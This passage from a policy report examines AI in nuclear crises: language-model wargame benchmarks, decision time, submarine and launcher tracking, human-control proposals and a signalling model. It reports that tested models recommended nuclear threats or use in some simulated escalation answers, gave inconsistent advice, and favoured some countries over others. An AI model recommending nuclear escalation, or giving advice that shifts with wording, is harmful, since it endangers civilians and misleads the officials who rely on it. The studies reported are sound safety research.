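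Seventy-six of the scenarios concerned escalation. In one, a rival's conventional strikes have destroyed half a country's nuclear arsenal. The model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers shuffled the options, changed which country was deciding and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers across the whole benchmark.

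The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 and 23 per cent of their answers on escalation. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. In Payne's game, it reached the "tactical use" level in 9 of 14 appearances. As an adviser in the other study, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 answers and nuclear threats in about 15 per cent. The studies differ in the model's role, the scoring, the deadlines and the presence of an opponent, among other things, so nobody can tell which difference mattered most. But the contrast suggests that a model's tendency to choose or recommend nuclear use depends on the setup.

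The benchmark's more worrying result is that the models were inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asks once cannot tell whether a second answer would differ. Asking repeatedly would expose the inconsistency, but a consistent model is not necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers.

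The share of nuclear threats and nuclear use also varied by country, averaging 31 per cent across the models when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution against calling this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines, which the models sometimes cited.

The difference matters most when analysts use a model to play the rival. In an informal test of newer models, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) asked whether a leader should destroy a missile battery in a crowded district to save as many of the leader's own civilians as the strike would kill. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China. American analysts who used this model to play China could end up with an unrealistically restrained rival. Fitoussi also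 found a related pattern, in which the enemy's nationality changed the answer, but it did not appear in Opus 5.5, a model from the same company.

### From simulated crises to real ones

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game between two nuclear-armed AI players and argue that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. It could come from the text the models were first trained on, from later training, from the prompt or from the rules of the game. The remedy depends on the cause, because a bad prompt is easy to rewrite but a habit learned in training may reappear in every office that uses the model.

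Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, asked GPT-4o mini to rate, from 0 to 100, its willingness to order an invasion, and varied seven facts in every possible combination across five scenarios. High public support at home raised the score by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. Each of the negative consequences, including civilian deaths, lowered it by 10 points or less. The model responded consistently to the facts, so its answers were not just noise. But average scores on the same test ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which means the choice of model could affect the advice more than any of those facts.

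A single question can also miss changes that build up during a crisis. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and scored how much civilian harm the models accepted. The average score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The benchmark's low rate of nuclear use may therefore understate how often the same models would recommend it after nine days of reading about attacks.

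Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people work through the same scenarios as the models. Payne describes the rate of nuclear use in his game as remarkably high by historical standards, but no president has faced the conditions of that game, in which territory is the only prize and play ends on turn 15. To show that models are more warlike than people, researchers would have to give both the same prompts and rules.

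AI Frontiers raises a more basic objection, that political leaders will never hand over a nuclear decision or follow a machine against their own judgement. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Payne agrees about launch authority. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but added that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. A leader who rejects a model's recommendation may still choose from options the model drafted, and is less likely to make a concession if those options don't include one.

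The models in these studies are also becoming outdated. Payne expected newer models to quickly replace those he tested, and by November 2026 Fitoussi was testing Claude Sonnet 5.5 where Payne had used Sonnet 4. A military system adds its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could alter the answers. Decisions about a current system should therefore give little weight to particular percentages. They should give more weight to the finding that advice changes with wording, role and repetition, because it has recurred across several generations of models and kinds of test. So far, there is stronger evidence that models give unstable advice in a crisis than that they give warlike advice.

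### Simulation as a way to explore

A language model may help planners think of ways a crisis could unfold, even if it is bad at predicting what will happen. Leo Keay argues for this use in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by RUSI, a London defence institute. There have been few nuclear crises, and games with human players are slow, but a model can play through a scenario hundreds of times.

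Keay considers Payne's scenarios too abstract and builds more specific ones, such as a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. He gives the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and makes it weigh escalation against restraint at each decision. In his simulations, nuclear use tended to begin when a side was about to lose the conventional war in the region, well before the state was in danger of collapse. It usually stayed limited and rarely brought a clear victory.

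Keay reports that exercises with human participants led him to the same view of when nuclear use is most plausible. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two sources were fully independent, because the model's source material included lessons from wargames.

Individual runs of a simulated crisis are more useful to planners than the totals. Suppose 60 runs out of 200 end in nuclear use, and in one of them the escalation starts when a blockading ship turns back a tanker carrying fuel for a hospital. Planners can ask whether each step in that run could really happen, and change their orders if it could. They cannot check the 30 per cent figure. It describes what one model wrote in response to one set of prompts, and treating it as the probability of a nuclear war would be a serious mistake.

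Matlin (2026), in *Position*, is stricter, arguing that no wargame run by language models should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. One reason is that a model may both play the countries and decide what happens to them, as in the Rivera game, where a language model also updated the state of the world each day. If a model acting as umpire describes a border clash as a massacre, it escalates the crisis before any player moves. Payne's fixed scoring avoided this problem, but its rules favoured the higher rung.

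Keay's proposal also risks a failure of strategic imagination, another danger on Matlin's list. A model trained on thousands of accounts of the Cuban crisis may produce 200 variations on it and still miss the way a new crisis would unfold. Planners can reduce this risk by writing down their own scenarios before they look at the model's.

Matlin would use open-ended wargames mainly to stress-test AI systems that may influence decisions. An armed force could test a proposed AI adviser in crises with and without deadlines, and give it an accident to explain. It could also include a settlement that would benefit both sides and see whether the adviser ever recommends it. The force would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

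## Decision time and the pressure to act first

In Payne's games, a deadline made GPT-5.2 far more likely to use nuclear weapons. Human leaders face deadlines too, and the time they have to decide depends partly on how fast each side's software works.

### A time budget for two rivals

Suppose a rival can strike 60 minutes after the first sign of preparation. The defender needs 45 minutes to detect and assess that sign, which leaves its leaders 15 minutes to deliberate and exchange messages. If AI cuts detection and assessment to 15 minutes, the leaders have 45 minutes. But if the rival then uses AI to plan its attack and cuts its preparation time to 25 minutes, the defender's leaders have only 10 minutes left after detection and assessment, less than they had before either side used AI.

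| Who has AI | Rival's preparation | Defender's assessment | Left to decide and talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 60 min | 45 min | 15 min |
| Defender only | 60 min | 15 min | 45 min |
| Both sides | 25 min | 15 min | 10 min |
| Rival only | 25 min | 45 min | None; the strike comes 20 min too soon |

If it takes 20 minutes to ask the rival a question and get an answer, leaders who have 45 minutes to decide can do this twice, but with only 10 or 15 minutes they would have to decide before the first answer arrived.

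The last row shows why neither state would choose to go without AI. If the two states are alike and the software helps with both attack and defence, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has more time to decide if it has AI, whatever the other does, but both would have more time if neither had it than if both did.

AI saved the defender 30 minutes and the rival 35. If it had saved the rival only 20, the defender would have had 25 minutes left, 10 more than at the start. The defender therefore loses time only if AI shortens the rival's preparation for an attack by more than it shortens the defender's assessment. It may not, because crews still have to fuel aircraft and load weapons, while assessment is mostly work with information. But a cyberattack, or a strike by missiles already on alert, needs little beyond planning and approval, and Pentagon officials already credit AI with shortening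 such work in the Middle East. AI does not change the flight time of an intercontinental missile, which is about half an hour.

Faster analysis may also not give leaders more time to decide. If a staff has an hour and finishes its assessment at minute 15, it can leave leaders the remaining 45 minutes, or it can recommend a response at minute 16. An early assessment also rests on less evidence. For example, an assessment finished at minute 15 cannot include images from a satellite pass at minute 30.

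### The case that AI gives leaders more time

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* argues that software could warn leaders of an attack earlier by working through large volumes of satellite, radar and intercepted data. Such software could also reject some false alarms by comparing data from different sensors, although most alarms would still be false because real attacks are very rare.

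Ford (2026), a former American arms-control official, suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that AI might let a president facing an incoming nuclear attack adjust the response plans by removing certain targets, adding others and seeing an estimate of the civilian deaths. The president would have only minutes to choose from a limited menu of prewritten plans. Ford admits he does not know the secret details, but his impression is that staff could do little to change these plans in that time. Hours of advice from experienced people would be better than AI, but Ford argues that no president will have that long.

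Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, proposes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that no AI-assisted software should select nuclear targets, either in war plans or during a war. He expects leaders under stress to trust the computer's list of options over their own judgement.

Ford is right to compare AI with the present system rather than an ideal one. But his argument leaves out that planners had months to examine the existing strike options. Nobody has examined an option that software wrote three minutes ago, and a president cannot examine it in the next three. In a false alarm the most valuable option is to wait, and a tool that makes strikes look more precise may make them easier to order.

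Staffs can get some of the benefit without this risk by doing the work before a crisis. A staff that had tested its options in peacetime would need less time to choose between them. Participants at a Federation of American Scientists workshop (2025) worried less about AI output that people could check without time pressure than about output meant to support a rapid decision. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how crises escalate, but opposes reducing the human role in launch decisions.

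### The case that AI leaves them less

Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, make the opposing case in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). They expect fast decision-support systems to push leaders to react quickly. A leader who cannot see why the software recommends something may miss context that would have been a reason to reject it. Even a user who understands the system may not have time to check its answer. Once officials expect decisions at this speed, a leader who wants to call the rival first has to justify the delay.

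The effect of losing decision time depends on how a state keeps its nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States hold some missiles ready to launch within minutes, so that they can fire on warning of an attack, before the incoming warheads land. According to SIPRI, France has no such policy, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. A false alarm is therefore more dangerous in Russia or the United States than in India. According to an article published by the Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence institution, people now have less time to verify an alert than at any point since the Cold War, but governments do not publish the figures that would confirm this.

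Ford accepts much of the worry about speed but sees the greater danger in conventional war. Leaders of two nuclear-armed states at war have to win battles while keeping the other side from using nuclear weapons, and striking a target can help with the first aim but ruin the second. A command bunker may control both tank divisions and nuclear missiles. If software picks it as a target in order to paralyse the tanks, the enemy may take the strike for the start of a nuclear attack and use its missiles before it loses them.

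Ford cites a report that an operator can approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. At 80 an hour, the operator has 45 seconds per target, which is hardly enough time to check what else a bunker controls. One remedy is for planners to list such sites in advance and have the software refer each one to a senior officer, but they can list only the sites they know about.

Attacks of this kind do not always lead to nuclear war. SIPRI notes that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the air attacks that could justify a nuclear response.

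### Warning without understanding

Both sides of this argument focus mostly on how much time leaders have. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), published by the Singapore institute RSIS, Dennis Phua argues that the order of events also matters. AI can detect and classify movements in seconds, but leaders still need time to weigh explanations, consult allies and consider how their own actions will look, so a warning can arrive well before anyone understands it.

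Phua's example is Joint Sword-2024A, the exercise China held around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after President Lai Ching-te's inauguration. Taiwan could see the ships and aircraft, but their deployment, like the American build-up before the Iran war, was consistent with more than one purpose.

Leaders often act before they understand a warning, because they need less confidence to take precautions than to conclude that an attack is coming. A government that thinks an attack unlikely may still move aircraft, increase surveillance and call its allies. Each step is sensible, but the rival may think the government is assembling an attack force, searching for targets and forming a coalition, so the precautions can change the crisis that the government is still trying to understand.

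Time to reconsider has mattered in past false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles than the five on his screen. In 1995 Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket, and Russia's leaders waited until it was clearly heading away. Phua does not claim that AI would have changed either outcome. Petrov's reasoning took only minutes, so a short interval can be enough for someone who knows what a real attack should look like.

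Phua would have leaders ask four questions before they act on an AI-enabled warning:

- Can others see the response?
- Can we reverse it if the assessment changes?
- Does it create commitments that are hard to undo?
- Does it narrow later options before we understand what is happening?

Calling in more analysts passes all four of Phua's tests. Dispersing bombers is reversible but visible, and a public promise to an ally fails all four. These distinctions would let a government act on an early warning without using all its available time on one large response. Phua accepts that delay is sometimes the greater risk, but his tests do not identify when this is so. Their results can also go out of date, because a rival's satellites may now detect a movement that was invisible ten years ago.

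### Why tracking nuclear forces rewards haste

A short deadline is less dangerous if a leader loses little by letting it pass. A second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate, is meant to make waiting safer in this way. A president who is sure that the country's nuclear-armed submarines will survive can wait to find out whether a warning is real. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, therefore treats second-strike forces as fundamental to how AI will affect stability.

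Better tracking could take away that assurance. Shanahan, Project Maven's former head, considers this an especially destabilising use of AI. Shanahan (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that if a rival could reliably find a state's missile submarines and mobile launchers, that state would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate and have more reason to strike first. The state doing the tracking would also feel pressure to strike. If it has located every enemy submarine tonight and may lose track of one tomorrow, its best chance to attack is tonight. In Schelling's terms, tracking makes a surprise attack more valuable, so a smaller fear of being attacked is enough to make both sides strike.

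Still, an attacker has to destroy nearly every launcher. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. Against 12 launchers, it has a 28 per cent chance of destroying them all (0.9 to the power of 12). Against 100, the chance is about 0.003 per cent, and it should expect 10 to survive. If better tracking raises the chance for each launcher to 98 per cent, the chance of destroying them all rises to 78 per cent against 12 launchers and 13 per cent against 100. A small arsenal therefore becomes vulnerable long before a large one does. SIPRI also concludes this, and expects large, varied arsenals to remain fairly secure but sees more risk for states such as North Korea, Pakistan and India.

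### Can anyone find the submarines?

China is working on a sensor network it calls "Transparent Ocean". Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, describes five layers: cabled listening posts on the seabed, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and AI software that combines their data, which Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain". Much of this is still research and prototypes. Horowitz thinks a fully transparent ocean is unlikely because underwater communication is so difficult. He is more concerned about American attack submarines operating near China, where geography favours the network.

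If a sensor can detect a quiet submarine 10 kilometres away, eight sensors in a line can cover a strait 160 kilometres wide. Covering 30 million square kilometres of open ocean would take at least 95,000. If AI doubled the detection range, that minimum would fall to about 24,000, but covering the area would still be an enormous task.

The most direct recent study is Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), which examines quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. It finds that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, improves detection. Sanchez calls the gain evolutionary and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

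Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reaches a similar view with a different argument. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russia and China keep theirs in bastions, defended waters near home where aircraft, mines and attack submarines can threaten a hunter. Stefanick expects new sensors to protect missile submarines more than they endanger them, because sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than across a distant ocean. Submarines have also become so quiet that they occasionally collide under water, and the side being hunted can use jamming and decoys.

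Others expect much faster change. An article in the UK Defence Journal suggests that by the 2030s sensors may make the oceans as transparent as radar made the skies. Asia Times reports Chinese claims that such a system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. It also reports a caution from two RUSI analysts that this would require many layers of connected sensors and a great deal of data on each target's sound. The sceptics have the better evidence for now. Forecasts about AI decades ahead deserve some suspicion, but theirs relies heavily on physics, since an algorithm cannot recover a sound that no sensor picked up.

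### Can anyone find the mobile missiles?

Missiles on trucks are probably at more risk. Radar satellites can image through cloud and darkness, and optical satellites can then identify what the radar finds. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* argues that combining them erodes the protection launchers get from moving and hiding, because a crew now has to fool several kinds of sensor at once. Russia and China depend on such launchers far more than the United States does, as Ford points out, so effective tracking would worry them most.

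American forces struggled even to find Iraq's Scud launchers in 1991, and finding a launcher is only the first step. A launcher that drives at 60 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 30 kilometres by the time a missile with a half-hour flight arrives. The possible area is up to 2,800 square kilometres, though roads and terrain reduce it. The attacker therefore needs almost continuous tracking and a weapon that can change course. The defender can use tunnels, decoys and attacks on the data links of the attacker's satellites. The United States faces the defender's problem with its own conventional launchers in the Pacific, and *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) proposes countering the enemy's surveillance to solve it.

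A state can feel vulnerable before it actually is. SIPRI thinks concern about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) raises a related fear, that a wide lead in AI could weaken the deterrence that has restrained the great powers. A government that believes this might build more missiles. It might also keep them ready to launch on warning, which, unlike building more, shortens decision time.

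### AI in nuclear command today

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited an article they had written two years earlier and found that, so far, the Pentagon's use of AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some nuclear work continues, for instance on protecting command networks from cyberattack. They also see modest progress towards agreement on human control, including China's joint statement with the United States in 2024.

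Their assessment seems to conflict with a statement Kimball quotes from the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. In March 2026 the commander called AI and machine learning "integral" to the command's mission, for analysing "vast data streams". The two accounts are compatible if AI is spreading through the analysis that feeds nuclear decisions while the launch system changes slowly. Shanahan warned of this in 2025. He had seen no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command system, but he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. He feared that leaders might not know AI had shaped what they were reading.

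Russia has an older form of automation called Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in case an attack killed its leaders. Ford describes it as apparently able to launch the remaining missiles by itself. In their original article in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, Scharre and Depp instead describe a system that passes launch authority to a relatively junior officer, so a person would still decide, but with almost no one left to consult.

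### Tests for human control

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements in favour of human control from seven nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. It finds no agreed definitions and no active talks on putting the principle into practice. The United States, which repeated its commitment in May 2026, promises to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. An officer who reads out a chatbot's summary might meet that wording. Russia objects to terms such as "meaningful human control" on the grounds that international law does not define them, which is true whatever Russia's motives.

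Inspectors could check compliance with several proposals from 2025 and 2026. Kimball wants AI used for early warning to have no physical connection to launch authority. A government can verify this in its own system by tracing the circuits. The rule would stop software from launching a missile, but a false warning could still reach the president through a person who believed it.

Shanahan's proposal to have analysts disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options addresses that gap. An auditor could pick a finished briefing and trace its claims back to their sources. Nobody traced the claims about the Chinese ship's cargo until aircraft were in the air.

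A proposal in War on the Rocks would set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. A numerical limit is harder to evade than one stated in words, but it is hard to prove that a system meets it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million alarms, testers would need about three million realistic trials without a failure. They could run that many only in simulation, which covers just the situations they thought to include. The limit would be more useful for comparing designs, since engineers could reject a change that clearly raised the estimated risk.

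Governments would still have to convince one another that people remain in control. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep command systems containing AI under human control. Kimball proposes that they also report regularly to a standing group of experts. Even with such reports, a rival has no obvious way to verify that a person makes the decision.

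None of these tests measures how long the person has to decide. A government could find out by including false alarms in a nuclear command exercise, without telling the players which warnings are false. It could record how many minutes remained when the assessment reached that person, and whether anyone asked to see the sensor data.

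## How automated analysis changes the sending and reading of signals

Leaders who have time to act in a crisis use some of it to send signals. They move a brigade, fly a reconnaissance aircraft along a border or hold their fire for two days, hoping the other side draws the right conclusion. Software on the receiving side now finds many of these acts in sensor data, labels them and ranks them for analysts. A signal can fail because the software misses it, or because the software detects such small gestures that making one no longer proves the sender's intentions.

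### A signal that the rival may not notice

Suppose a state wants its rival to give way over a disputed island. If the state sends a signal, it loses *c* whether or not anyone notices. The rival yields only if its analysis detects the signal, which happens with probability *q*. If the rival yields, a resolute state gains *H* and a bluffing state gains *L*, where *H* is larger because the resolute state cares more about the island.

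Each kind of state sends the signal if its expected gain is greater than the cost. The signal therefore separates resolute states from bluffers only if

*qL* < *c* < *qH*

With *L* = 4 and *H* = 10, a change in *q* can break this condition in either direction.

| Cost *c* | Chance of notice *q* | Bluffer expects (*qL*) | Resolute state expects (*qH*) | Who sends the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
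| 6 | 1 | 4 | 10 | Only the resolute state |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | Neither |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3 | Only the resolute state |
| 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 10 | Both |

The signal that costs 6 might be a long naval deployment. When the rival is certain to notice it, only a resolute state will deploy. If *q*, the chance that the rival notices, drops to 0.5, even the resolute state would spend 6 to gain 5 on average, so it keeps its ships in port. The rival sees no deployment and may wrongly conclude that the state is bluffing.

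The signal that costs 1.5 might be a fuel convoy sent towards the border. While the rival notices only three convoys in ten, bluffers don't send them, so a convoy is good evidence of resolve. If the rival buys software that detects every convoy, a bluffer can expect to gain 4 by spending 1.5, so it will send one too. A sensible rival would soon stop yielding to convoys, and in a fuller model bluffers would send them only some of the time. Either way, a convoy no longer identifies a resolute state.

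A resolute state can still signal its resolve when detection improves, but it has to spend more. As *q* rises from 0.3 to 1, the amount it must spend to distinguish itself from a bluffer rises from just over 1.2 to just over 4, while its expected net gain rises from 1.8 to nearly 6. But costlier signals tend to be larger military moves, which can raise the risk of war.

The resolute state also has to know that *q* has changed, unless it chooses a cost that works over a wide range of *q*. A signal that costs 4.5 separates the two kinds of state at any *q* above 0.45. The width of that range depends on how far apart *H* and *L* are. If *H* were 5 instead of 10, any signal that worked at *q* = 1 would fail by the time *q* fell to 0.8.

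The model assumes that both kinds of state face the same signalling cost, know *q* and care only about average gains. It assumes that the rival always yields to a signal it notices, and that the signal does not improve the sender's chances in a war, which is untrue of most mobilisations. It also assumes that the software never reports a signal nobody sent. If it does so with probability *f* and the rival yields to these false reports too, sending a real signal raises the chance of success by only *q* − *f*. If the software catches nine real signals in ten but *f* is 0.4, *q* − *f* is 0.5, and the resolute state again refuses to send a signal that costs 6.

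A rival has noticed a signal only if it has understood it. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* argues more generally that a deterrent threat works only if the adversary perceives and understands it. Suppose a rival's software detects a ship movement 95 per cent of the time and flags it as unusual in 80 per cent of those cases, and 60 per cent of flagged movements reach the leader's brief. Then *q*, the probability that the rival notices the signal, is about 0.46. A sender who knows only that the rival has excellent satellites could easily believe it is twice as high.

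### Troop movements

Commercial satellites and detection models have probably raised *q* most for small movements on land. A state that once had to parade a division to be sure its rival would notice may now need to move only a few dozen trucks. As with the fuel convoy, those trucks will be weaker evidence once both sides know that the rival counts them.

The same software also helps the state reading the signals by detecting more of what Jervis called indices, such as field hospitals filling up. However, a rival that knows about the software can stage them.

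A crisis can also lower *q*. Software that ranks movements by how unusual they are will rank one brigade's movement high in a quiet month, but may rank it twentieth when twenty other units are moving. A state that wanted to send a limited signal then would have to move more troops to be noticed, which would give the rival more reason to fear an attack.

### Surveillance flights

A flight along a rival's coast collects intelligence and also shows that a state is willing to take risks, including risks to the crew. CNAS surveyed Americans about attacks on drones and on crewed aircraft, and found that the public valued military personnel well beyond the cost of the lost equipment. Sending a drone therefore risks less, which in the model makes it easier for a bluffing state to do.

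In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The absence of a crew made the incident easier to contain, but it also means that a government risks less by sending a drone than by sending a crewed aircraft.

A state can still convey resolve with uncrewed flights if it sends enough of them. If a crewed flight costs 4.5 units and a drone flight costs 1.5, three drone flights cost as much as one crewed flight. But if the drones fly every day, the rival's software will learn to classify them as routine, and a flight meant as a warning will not stand out.

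### Pauses meant as restraint

A pause in operations is difficult to detect because it is an absence of activity. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), defence researcher Burgess Laird warns that a commander may reduce operations to make room for talks, while autonomous weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity respond to the lull by attacking. Laird adds that such weapons could also mistake a show of resolve for preparations to attack. Both predictions concern systems that armed forces had not yet fielded, and both depend on programming that a careful military could avoid.

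Decision-support software can have trouble telling a deliberate pause in strikes from a quiet spell. If each day is treated as independent of the others, a state that has been launching strikes on 80 per cent of days would go two days without one by chance only 4 per cent of the time. For a state that has been striking on 30 per cent of days, the figure is 49 per cent, and it would have to hold fire for nine days to reach the same 4 per cent. A state fighting at a low intensity therefore has to pause for longer before anyone can notice.

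A rival may misread even a pause that everybody notices, since an army may stop to negotiate or to bring up ammunition. An army that stops for ammunition loses little, because it needed to pause anyway. A pause is better evidence of restraint when the side that stops was winning and could have taken more ground.

People misread pauses long before they had software. The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam for 37 days from Christmas Eve 1965, hoping to start talks. Hanoi called it a trick, and American commanders complained that North Vietnam was using the time to move supplies south. Announcing the purpose and length of a pause would help both software and people interpret it, although a deceiver could make the same announcement just as easily.

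### RAND's wargame with thinking machines

In 2020 RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which included a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia. In the game, China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, gives a move-by-move account of it.

China opened by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack meant to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI decision-support system, but the attack had little effect because the carrier was so old-fashioned. The United States and Japan then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to run fully autonomously. China watched the exercise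 but took no action.

China's AI then directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans noticed the blockade but did not understand its purpose. After it failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The Japanese and American forces then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the war.

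China answered with a full missile attack on the fleets around the islands. Japan and the United States took casualties and withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

The one-ship blockade shows why *q* has to include understanding the signal. The Americans certainly detected the destroyer, but a signal nobody can interpret has little more effect than one nobody sees. China then switched to a signal that was much harder to overlook.

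The Sasakawa Peace Foundation suggests that attacking uncrewed systems seemed low-risk because nobody would die. But Japan and the United States regarded the losses as unacceptable, and their reply killed a crew. If one side places the threshold at the first death and the other at the first ship sunk, inadvertent escalation becomes likely.

RAND also considered whether people or machines made the decisions and which of them were exposed to attack. It judged escalation less likely when people decide and machines are exposed, which roughly described the American and Japanese forces, and most likely when machines decide and people are exposed, which was closer to China's. But the less escalatory arrangement left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves. A government that expects to be left reacting to a rival may be reluctant to keep people in charge of decisions.

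RAND's game also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, yet that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment, and these two findings are in tension. RAND also reported that players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. The only documented reaction is China's decision to watch the exercise. The lack of other reactions is not surprising, because a warship with its missile defences on automatic looks much like one whose crew is still in charge.

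The game is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would. RAND called its report exploratory, and different players could have produced a different outcome. Neither China nor the United States had such forces at the time, so the participants had to imagine how the machines would behave. RAND also concluded, before modern language models existed, that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Modern models can at least discuss why a rival might send one destroyer to a particular port, but in Payne's games they usually mistook accidents for deliberate moves.

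Breaking Defense (2024) describes a later tabletop exercise about a South China Sea crisis in 2030, again with large uncrewed forces on both sides. It points out that remote control sharply limits what human operators can perceive, even when the link is working. The operator of a distant drone may therefore miss a signal that a pilot in a cockpit would have seen.

### How practitioners judge acts that involve AI

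Leaders may respond differently to an event if they learn that software took part in it. *Algorithms and Influence: Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments that tested this by presenting American national security experts with hypothetical crises between states. The experiments varied whether AI or people had analysed the intelligence, and whether an accident that killed American troops involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon or only human operators.

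The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence. They also thought the accident more deserving of retaliation when the rival's weapon used AI. The events in each comparison were otherwise similar.

The reluctance to act on AI analysis could help or harm. It would have helped in the case of the Chinese cargo ship, where officers acted on a false report, although many of them may not have known that the report came from a chatbot. In the signalling model, this reluctance makes the rival less responsive to signals that its software detects. If leaders ignore half of the genuine signals that reach them through AI, a *q* of 1 falls to 0.5 and the resolute state stops paying for the naval deployment.

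Military training may also affect how people treat machine advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the aircraft-identification experiment from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Of the 529 cadets invited from a compulsory international relations course, 236 completed the experiment. The study compared their results with those of 702 members of the public from nine countries who resembled the cadets in age and education.

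The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's, which is encouraging, but the reason is unclear. It could be what West Point teaches its students about AI and weapons, or how it selects them. The cadets also volunteered in return for a small amount of course credit, so the more diligent ones may have been more likely to take part. The result may not extend to reading signals, because identifying an aircraft is much easier than deciding what a flight was meant to convey.

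A plausible explanation for the finding on retaliation is that people blame an operator's mistake on the operator, but see letting unreliable software control weapons as recklessness by the government. The experiment didn't establish this. Its subjects were also Americans answering a survey about American deaths, so Chinese or Russian officials might react differently.

Another study suggests that AI can make people cautious rather than angry. The VCU Wilder School, a public affairs school in Virginia, describes two large simulations by a researcher named Whyte with military and policy professionals. When AI had authority to make decisions, the participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence. When it served only as a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in a traditional crisis. The two studies are compatible, because people may be cautious while unsure what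 an AI system is doing and harsh once it has killed someone.

### Blaming the machine

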